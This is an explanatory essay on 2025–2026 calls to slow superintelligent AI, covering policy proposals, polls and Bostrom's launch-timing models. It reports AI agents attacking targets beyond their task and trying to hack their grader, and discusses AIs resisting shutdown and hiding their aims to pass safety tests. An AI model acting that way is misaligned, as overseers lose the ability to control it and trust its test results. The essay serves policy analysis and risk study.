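# Calls to slow the development of superintelligent AI, and how to respond to attacks on AI developers

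## What the calls to slow down ask for, and the danger they cite

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners, politicians and, more recently, some heads of those companies have called for developers to slow down or not build it at all. In 2026 a few people turned to violence. On 10 April, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), someone attacked the home of Altman, chief executive of OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), with an incendiary weapon. PauseAI, a campaign group, condemned the attack and all other violence in the statement. The people who sign letters and draft bills for a slowdown want quite different things, and it is hard to judge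 their case, or the risk that someone will take it as a reason for violence, without knowing which proposal they support.

A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, from longer testing to a full stop. A *pause* is a temporary stop to a stated kind of AI work, with a date or a condition for resuming. A *ban* is a prohibition with no set end. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. The *probability of catastrophe* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills all or most people. "AI risk", as people ordinarily use the term, is much broader and includes harms such as an AI system putting millions of people out of work or helping a terrorist.

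### Why superintelligence might be catastrophic

The basic argument has five steps.

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, so it could arrive soon and with little warning.
2. Developers do not write an AI system's aims into it line by line. They train it on examples and rewards, and they cannot yet tell from the result how it will behave in situations that the training did not include.
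3. Whatever a system is aiming at, it will usually get further with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. A system whose aims differ from those its makers intended would therefore have reason to resist them.
4. A superintelligent system would outdo people at hacking, persuasion, planning and science, which are the very things people would need in order to stop it.
5. A serious mistake in the first such system might then be one that nobody gets to correct.

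Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, put the conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Others who want a slowdown have a longer and milder list of worries. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, for instance, lists economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security risks and extinction, so someone who thinks step 5 is far-fetched can still sign it.

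There is now some evidence for steps 2 and 3. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He points out that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and the damage it describes would fall far short of everyone dying.

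Sceptics mostly object first to step 3, which describes an agent with one stable aim that it pursues in every situation. The systems that companies train don't look much like this. They are inconsistent, they pick up many half-formed tendencies from training, and their faults tend to appear early, while people can still fix them. If capabilities grow gradually and engineers fix faults along the way, there may never be a single launch on which everything depends. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue roughly this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control.

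Amodei takes the dangers more seriously than they do, yet he has complained of a "hidden assumption" among pessimists that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *On the adolescence of technology*, replied that this is "a carefully argued conclusion", not an assumption. Both could be partly right, because pessimists do have arguments for expecting more capable systems to become more single-minded, but these arguments concern systems that nobody has yet been able to examine.

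The two camps mainly disagree about whether dealing with the faults of weak systems prepares people to deal with the faults of strong ones. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle this. People discovered it and the damage was small, as sceptics would expect. But step 3 would also lead one to expect agents to target their own grader.

The central question is so open that estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from nearly zero to nearly certain. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the probability far higher for anything that companies build with present methods. Amodei dislikes making such estimates at all. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he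 rejects the picture of developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" and holds that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection seems fair, because Amodei explains well why care matters but offers little on why it would be enough.

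### How fast AI was moving in late 2026

Step 1 has advanced the most. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged into its own software. If this trend continues far enough, it leads to *recursive self-improvement*, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. "We are not there yet", the company wrote, but it added that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. By September Amodei was writing that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. Officials had also begun to react. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its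 models and split the release into restricted tiers.

Forecasts of where this leads, and when, differ widely. Semafor reported that Amodei, in an essay earlier in 2026, thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades. Respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116, nearly seventy years later. The survey predates the systems of 2026, and the dates would probably be earlier if it were repeated today. But if this population of experts had a settled view, two questions that sound so similar should not produce dates that far apart.

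Much of the testimony about speed also comes from companies with a commercial interest in AI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some people read Amodei's September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But marketing doesn't easily explain why people have resigned. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thinks AI is already progressing too fast. Mowshowitz, who reports the resignation, adds that the companies discourage current employees from speaking about existential risk, which they presumably wouldn't do if they wanted to advertise by frightening people.

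### Five calls

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the first call for a slowdown to reach a wide public. Its open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading lab did so. The letter is now mainly of historical interest, although many people still have it in mind when they argue about "the pause".

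Yudkowsky and Soares went much further in their September 2025 book. They want an international treaty that would gather the chips capable of training or running more powerful AI into sites monitored by several governments. The treaty would allow only very small private holdings (they suggest at most eight of the best graphics processors of 2024). It would also ban research into more efficient AI methods, because better methods let people do more with fewer chips.

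A month later, the Future of Life Institute also published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and stay under control, and the public strongly supports it. They define superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition above. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon among the first signatories. The list later grew to at least 71,390 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's count, which includes 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

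The next call came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list made that day by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The total soon passed 1,300, and Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among them. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

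The signatories of the open letter want a way to slow development and take no position on when to use it, though news reports tended to present the letter as a demand to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), also reads it as a request for governments to prepare mechanisms for later coordination, without asking anyone to change the pace now. The limited scope of the request probably helped the letter gather signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

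Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. He wants the pace to change soon, but writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company (a company building the most capable models) would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they can check training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that pacing is needed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

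### Six questions to put to any call

The differences are easier to see with a fixed set of questions.

1. **Who must slow?** It may be one company, one country's companies, or everyone. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a situation in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. A call to everyone and a call to one firm have to deal with that in different ways.
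2. **Which work stops?** Candidates include training larger models, using AI to do AI research, releasing models to the public, and publishing research.
3. **What triggers it?** Some calls apply at once. Others wait for a test result, an accident or a later political decision.
4. **How long does it last?** Delay has costs as well as benefits, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a model of how the two trade off.
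5. **Who checks?** A promise that nobody can verify gives rivals little reason to keep theirs.
6. **What ends it?** A date ends a pause whether or not anything has become safer. A condition may never come true, and somebody has to decide whether it has.

| Call | Who must slow | Which work stops | Trigger | How long | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None; start at once | At least six months | No named inspector, though the pause had to be verifiable | The calendar; labs and outside experts write safety protocols meanwhile |
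| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Every country, by treaty | Training and running more powerful AI; research into more efficient methods; large unmonitored stocks of chips | None; start at once | No date | Observers from several treaty powers | No fixed test; they hope for far better understanding, perhaps from people with enhanced intelligence |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Everyone, by implication | Developing superintelligence; AI tools can continue | None; start at once | No date | Left open | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public buy-in |
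| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet; automated AI development is the target | A later decision | Left open | Tools that do not yet exist | Left open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier companies in democracies, then worldwide if possible | Nothing outright; capabilities improve more slowly | Already here: AI speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack | No date; he sees great value in "an extra year or two" | Outside evaluators embedded in each company | No general end; safeguards catch up and evaluators confirm it |

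The *Statement on Superintelligence* falls between a pause and a ban. Like a pause, it sets conditions for resuming, but it gives no date and names no body with the authority to declare the conditions met. A few dissenting scientists can always deny that there is a scientific consensus, so in practice it would work as a ban until a government decided otherwise.

President Trump opposes a slowdown on the grounds that China would win, Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). This is a serious objection to any call for American companies to stop while Chinese ones continue. It does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, because their treaty binds China too, so the objector would have to argue instead that China would refuse to sign or would cheat. Amodei tries to meet the objection in advance by pairing his slowdown with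 restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a state newspaper in Beijing, criticized his plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" can reply that they have not yet asked anyone to slow down.

Amodei asks what anyone would have done with the extra time the 2023 letter called for. He thinks the models of that period were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) in dangerous models, and compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may well be right about 2023. His objection applies to a pause of fixed length, since everyone could resume after six months knowing no more than before. But it has little force against the Statement, because its prohibition would stay in place if the time were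 wasted.

The complaint that a slowdown would lead to deaths by delaying medical advances is strongest against Yudkowsky and Soares, who would restrict research and computing power very broadly. The Statement's signatories can say that they want AI tools for medicine to go ahead. A critic might answer that companies build these tools and their most general systems from the same models, which makes it hard to prohibit the general systems and keep the tools. That is a good objection, but it is about where to draw the line between the two, and a critic who makes it has already accepted that there could be such a line.

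Amodei blurs this in his second essay, where he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first depends on whether others stop. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. His answer would show whether he disagrees with the campaigners about diplomacy and inspection or about the danger itself. If he would oppose even that pause, no treaty, however well designed, would change his mind.

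### New demands in the autumn of 2026

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Because the ban is permanent, the sixth question has no answer for it, and this half of the bill is stricter than the Statement, which allows for its prohibition to be lifted. Read literally, "surpasses human intellectual capabilities" is also a lower bar than greatly exceeding the best humans at nearly everything, so the bill could ban systems that the Statement would permit.

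Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, is more specific than his first. It proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a version of this limit, but with a wait of only 14 days. Reuters pointed out the gap, and Parekh (2026) repeats the point in *AI*. There may be a decent reason for it, since a company that waits alone is at a disadvantage, while a law would make its competitors wait too. Even so, the gap shows how far voluntary pacing falls short of what its best-known advocate thinks the law should require.

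Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with this news. According to UA.News, Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, that smaller research runs would continue, and that he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. This is a pause by the definitions above, because it temporarily stops a stated kind of work and has a date and a condition. Since Amodei had just announced this pause, he evidently meant a pause of AI development as a whole when he wrote that pausing was infeasible.

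A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, which proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This is a different kind of answer to the second question from Amodei's, which would limit how fast AI advances. Their limits would still allow development to continue past the point where the Statement's signatories want everyone to stop.

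Critics found the November proposals too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short and says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worry about who would do the checking and how. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could amount to "safety-washing", with companies continuing dangerous work with official approval.

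Charlie Bullock, of the legal research institute LawAI, likes much of the essay but doubts the company's sincerity. He writes that Anthropic has so far backed only one federal bill, and that the bill did none of the sensible things Amodei describes. The plan could be a good one even if Anthropic never lobbies for it, but the company's sincerity matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to rely on companies' promises.

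### What the public wants

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. The figure 64% appears in three places with a different meaning each time, so it is easy to confuse them.

The best-documented 64% figure comes from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published on 8 October by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel designed to represent the US population between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Asked about the pace of AI development, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast", according to Ortutay and Sanders. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government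 to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

An older poll, run in 2025 by the organisers of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, found that 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% favoured the status quo, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025). The organisers' obvious interest in the result is a reason to give it less weight than the AP-NORC figure, but not to ignore it.

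The third comes from the Democratic pollster David Shor, whose numbers Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter around the start of October. It found that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but it does not directly measure whether they want development slowed. The same issue of the newsletter includes a claim by the betting site Polymarket that nearly eight in ten Americans favour slowing or stopping AI development. Polymarket's post names neither the pollster nor the question, so the figure is best not relied on until both are known.

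CBS News and YouGov asked more directly about the remedy in a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development to slow down but that very few want it to stop. This need not conflict with the organisers' poll, in which a clear majority backed a prohibition, because that poll asked about superintelligence that nobody has shown to be safe, while CBS News and YouGov asked about AI in general. Politicians who cite either poll in support of a bill should check whether the bill covers AI in general or only superintelligence.

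Two more surveys measured worry about AI but not support for a remedy. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society. One-third see a high risk that it will cause human extinction, compared with 73% who see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% who see a high risk of many jobs disappearing (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The public's reasons for wanting AI to slow down therefore overlap only partly with the argument about superintelligence. Someone who fears losing a trucking job may lose interest in a treaty that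 still allows self-driving trucks.

It is also unclear how many votes depend on this. Shor found that the importance of AI to voters rose as much in one week of that autumn as in the whole year before. AI then ranked 22nd among the 39 issues on his list, about level with crime.

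## Weighing a delay against what it costs

A slowdown may lower the probability of catastrophe, but people will keep dying of disease and old age while it lasts, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might have saved many of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a series of mathematical models to weigh the reduced risk against those deaths. Some of the results are startling, especially from a philosopher who did much to make people worry about extinction. The basic model is worth checking, which takes only a calculator, because most of the results depend on a few assumptions.

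Bostrom compares fast AI development to heart surgery, whereas its critics often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease is unlikely to die on any given day without the operation, but the disease will eventually kill them. The operation could kill them today or give them many more years. If they wait, they may find a better surgeon, or they may die first. Bostrom points out that some 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

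The comparison with surgery works best on the *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. Bostrom adopts this view throughout the paper. The *impersonal view* also counts people who may or may not come to exist. On that view, extinction is much worse than eight billion deaths because it also rules out every later generation. The comparison then fits poorly, since a patient's death during surgery does not end the human race.

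### Launch now or never

Bostrom's first model has only two options: launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy whenever

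(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97.1%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same test would allow a risk of at most 33%. The test also assumes everybody gets the treatment. If one person in ten got it and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%.

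### When to launch

Safety researchers can make use of extra time, so in his second model Bostrom lets the launch date vary. The model needs four numbers:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
- g is the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. The calculation uses the equivalent continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g).

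After t years the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt), and someone alive today can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years they then gain.

To find the best date, consider someone who is still alive when the risk stands at p, and who could launch now or wait a little longer. For each year of waiting they gain a year of ordinary life, plus rp/m₁ years because the launch becomes safer. They lose m₀(1 − p)/m₁ years because they might die before it happens. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss:

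1 + rp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

This rearranges to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

which is the highest risk at which it makes sense to launch. The time that safety work needs to bring the risk down from p₀ to this limit is the best delay, T:

T = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk is already below the limit, T comes out negative and the best choice is to launch at once.

With a starting risk of 50% and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105, the limit is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%, and the best delay is 9.4 years. If safety work removes 50% a year, the limit drops to 3.4% and the best delay to 3.9 years. If it removes only 1% a year, the limit is 69%. The starting risk of 50% is below that, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

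In the model, the people with the least safety progress launch soonest because waiting reduces their risk very little, while 2.5% of the population still dies each year. Delays are longest when progress is moderately slow. From a starting risk of 50%, the delay peaks at about 9.6 years, when safety work removes 7% or 8% of the risk a year. With no safety progress, the limit becomes 1 − m₁/m₀, or 97.1%, the same as in the launch-or-never test.

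The delays printed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for this model all match the formula except one. For a starting risk of 95% and safety gains of 1% a year, the paper gives 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

It helps to see what people would gain and lose at different dates. These figures come from the formula for E(t), with a starting risk of 50% and safety gains of 10% a year:

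| Launch after | Risk at launch | Share of today's people who die before launch | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 0% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 30% | 12% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 6% | 39% | 813 years |
| 30 years | 2% | 53% | 668 years |
| Never | none | everyone, eventually | 40 years |

Life expectancy changes slowly around the best date. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their 910-year life expectancy could wait almost 20 years, and would then face a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. So even a modest concern for anything besides their own lifespan, such as whether anyone lives after them, would double the delay.

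The starting risk, p₀, doesn't appear in the formula for the limit, so people who believe the risk is 80% today should launch at the same 18.6% as people who believe it is 50%. In this model, their disagreement only affects how long to wait, which is 13.8 years at 80% and 9.4 at 50%. Because the limit stays the same as the risk falls, each year of safety work shortens the remaining delay by exactly one year. This answers one reader's worry that the model might give a three-year delay every time anyone used it, so that the launch would never come.

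The model's death rate is a bigger problem. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. In the model, 2.5% die each year, more than three times as many. Bostrom chose that rate to give the right average lifespan, but most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away. A constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years, which makes a short delay look worse than it is.

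With a death rate of 0.75% in the formula, the highest acceptable risk falls from 18.6% to 6% and the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 20. But 0.75% is too low, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The right values for this example lie between the two results.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

In the basic model, a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as next year, but few people make choices that way. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + 0.03). With no safety progress, it falls from 97% without discounting to 44%.

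Bostrom also considers the case where life after a successful launch is better as well as longer. If each later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the delays get shorter again. This effect is limited, because a better life also gives people more to lose if the launch goes wrong, and so more reason to make it safe. With a 3% discount rate and safety gains of 10% a year, it is worth waiting whenever the risk is above 34%, even if the life on offer is infinitely good. If the improvement is large enough, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to begin.

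The last adjustment is for risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length, and he bases the degree of risk aversion on studies of how people value years of life. The resulting risk aversion is mild, since someone with these preferences would still accept the gamble if the chance of doubling their life (measured in discounted years) were above 60%, even with up to a 40% chance of immediate death. It is hard to believe that most people would accept that much risk.

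The table shows the delays for a starting risk of 50%. Each row adds one assumption to the row before it.

| Assumptions | Safety gains of 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Plus 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Plus later life twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Plus risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

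When safety work halves the risk every year, the launch dates recommended by all four versions differ by at most nine months, so nobody needs to settle what a distant year of life is worth. When it removes only 1% of the risk a year, the recommendation ranges from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, depending on preferences that people can hardly state precisely. Anyone who confidently recommends launching or waiting in the slow case is therefore making a claim about those preferences.

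### Why Bostrom favours a short pause late

Bostrom doubts that safety work would proceed at the constant rate assumed so far. He divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1 nobody has a system capable of superintelligence, so safety researchers have to work with weaker ones. Phase 2 begins when developers have such a system but have not yet launched it at scale. Researchers can then test that system and use its abilities in their work, so Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", a burst of fast progress that slows as they solve the easier problems.

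In his scenarios, safety work removes 5% or 10% of the risk a year during Phase 1. When Phase 2 begins, the rate jumps to 70% a year for weeks or months. It then falls to 25% for about a year, to 5% or 10% for several years, and finally to 2%.

The basic formula shows why these rates lead to a short pause. While safety work removes 70% of the risk a year, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. That threshold rises to 8% when the rate falls to 25% a year, to 32% at 5%, and to 54% at 2%. Most people who are still waiting when the burst ends will find that the risk is below the new threshold, so they should launch. Bostrom's fuller calculations, which include discounting and risk aversion, often give pauses of a few months or years.

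They also show why he wants the pause late, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk is 50%. A year's pause during Phase 1, when safety progress cuts the risk by 5% a year, lowers it to 47.5%. If the period of fastest safety progress in Phase 2 lasts four months, a year's pause at the start of Phase 2 lowers it to about 28%. In many of his scenarios, it is even best to hurry through Phase 1 to reach the faster safety progress sooner.

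This is a good argument against pausing too early. Amodei used the same logic when he complained about the 2023 letter that the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them. But the 70% is a guess. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect a burst, but nobody has observed one.

The model also puts all the danger at the moment of launch. Bostrom concedes in a note that there may be no single such moment, but he expects the main points to carry over to a more gradual process. That is doubtful for a late pause, in which a company holds a system capable of superintelligence for months and experiments on it. If the system can escape or do damage during that time, the pause is dangerous too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still scoring their work.

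*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) deals with this more directly, because its model includes the danger during development and during the pause. It gives a condition for choosing between two start dates for a pause when the aim is to lower the probability of catastrophe. Developers who pause later may learn more from each month of pausing, and what they learn has less time to go out of date. But they continue development between the two dates without that knowledge, and the danger during the pause may be greater.

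In one scenario, a developer has a 12-month lead over its rivals and uses all of it to pause, moving its research computing power to safety. Safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. If the pause starts at the Automated Coder milestone, roughly when AI can take over an AI company's programming, the probability of catastrophe falls by 60 percentage points, to 15%. Starting later doesn't reduce the risk any further. These numbers are also assumptions, but under them the best pause starts before Bostrom's would. "Late" might mean when AI starts to do most of the work of building AI, and that may already have happened, by Anthropic's account of its own code.

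Bostrom's most elaborate model adds safety tests. Decision-makers don't know how dangerous the system is, so they start by treating seven possible risks, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time safety work has removed another 20% of the risk, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, their average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. They can then launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, which is better than fixing a date in advance.

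This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer a slowdown that ends when a condition is met to one that ends on a set date. But it depends on dangerous systems failing the tests. Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!*, when discussing Amodei's views, that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or abilities. Such a system would pass the tests, and each pass would make its owners more confident.

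### Whose interests count, and who decides

Readers of the paper objected most to its starting view. Several pointed out that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. One critic proposed asking any politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Nearly all would call it a catastrophe, though on the paper's view it need not be bad for anyone.

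Bostrom replied that he would not defend this view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it might be one part of a more complex view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend much more on current amenities than on preventing climate change. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic's argument is stronger, because a government can do little to protect future people from climate change and still refuse to risk human extinction.

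The defence that the paper covers only one part of ethics would also be stronger if Bostrom kept to it. The title mentions "existing people", and he writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. But he also declares without qualification that surgery is the right analogy and Russian roulette the wrong one. Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, accuses him of preparing a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If someone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only exploring one perspective.

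A second objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader applied this to a case in which killing 97% of people for certain would give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, but the launch-or-never test gives the same result for it as for a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader argued that the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the certain killing could have descendants.

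Bostrom replied that the test was meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. This is fair about the 97%, but the objection still applies with a smaller number. Under the basic model in the worked example above, killing 19% of humanity to extend everyone else's life is no worse than the recommended launch.

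His other answer was that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected outcomes are the same. He also noted that many people care about how unequal the outcomes are, and a lottery that kills some and favours others is very unequal. Both are good replies, but the first relies on moral rules that the models leave out. If it matters how a death comes about, it also matters whether the people who might die agreed to the risk. "Allowing progress" also understates what a company does when it decides to launch a system that it believes has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

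The surgery analogy fails on consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even with excellent odds, but a few companies or governments developing superintelligence would be imposing the risk on everybody. Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. When a reader complained that the analysis leaves out the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that the outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how to nudge them. That may be realistic, but it doesn't give anyone permission to take the risk on other people's behalf.

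Consent matters all the more because people's interests differ. In the basic model with safety gains of 10% a year, someone with eight years left to live should accept a 50% risk at once, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward. People who think a life is more or less complete at 70 would favor a later date, since the young would have much to lose and the old little to gain. Bostrom rejects that idea, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health.

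### If future generations count

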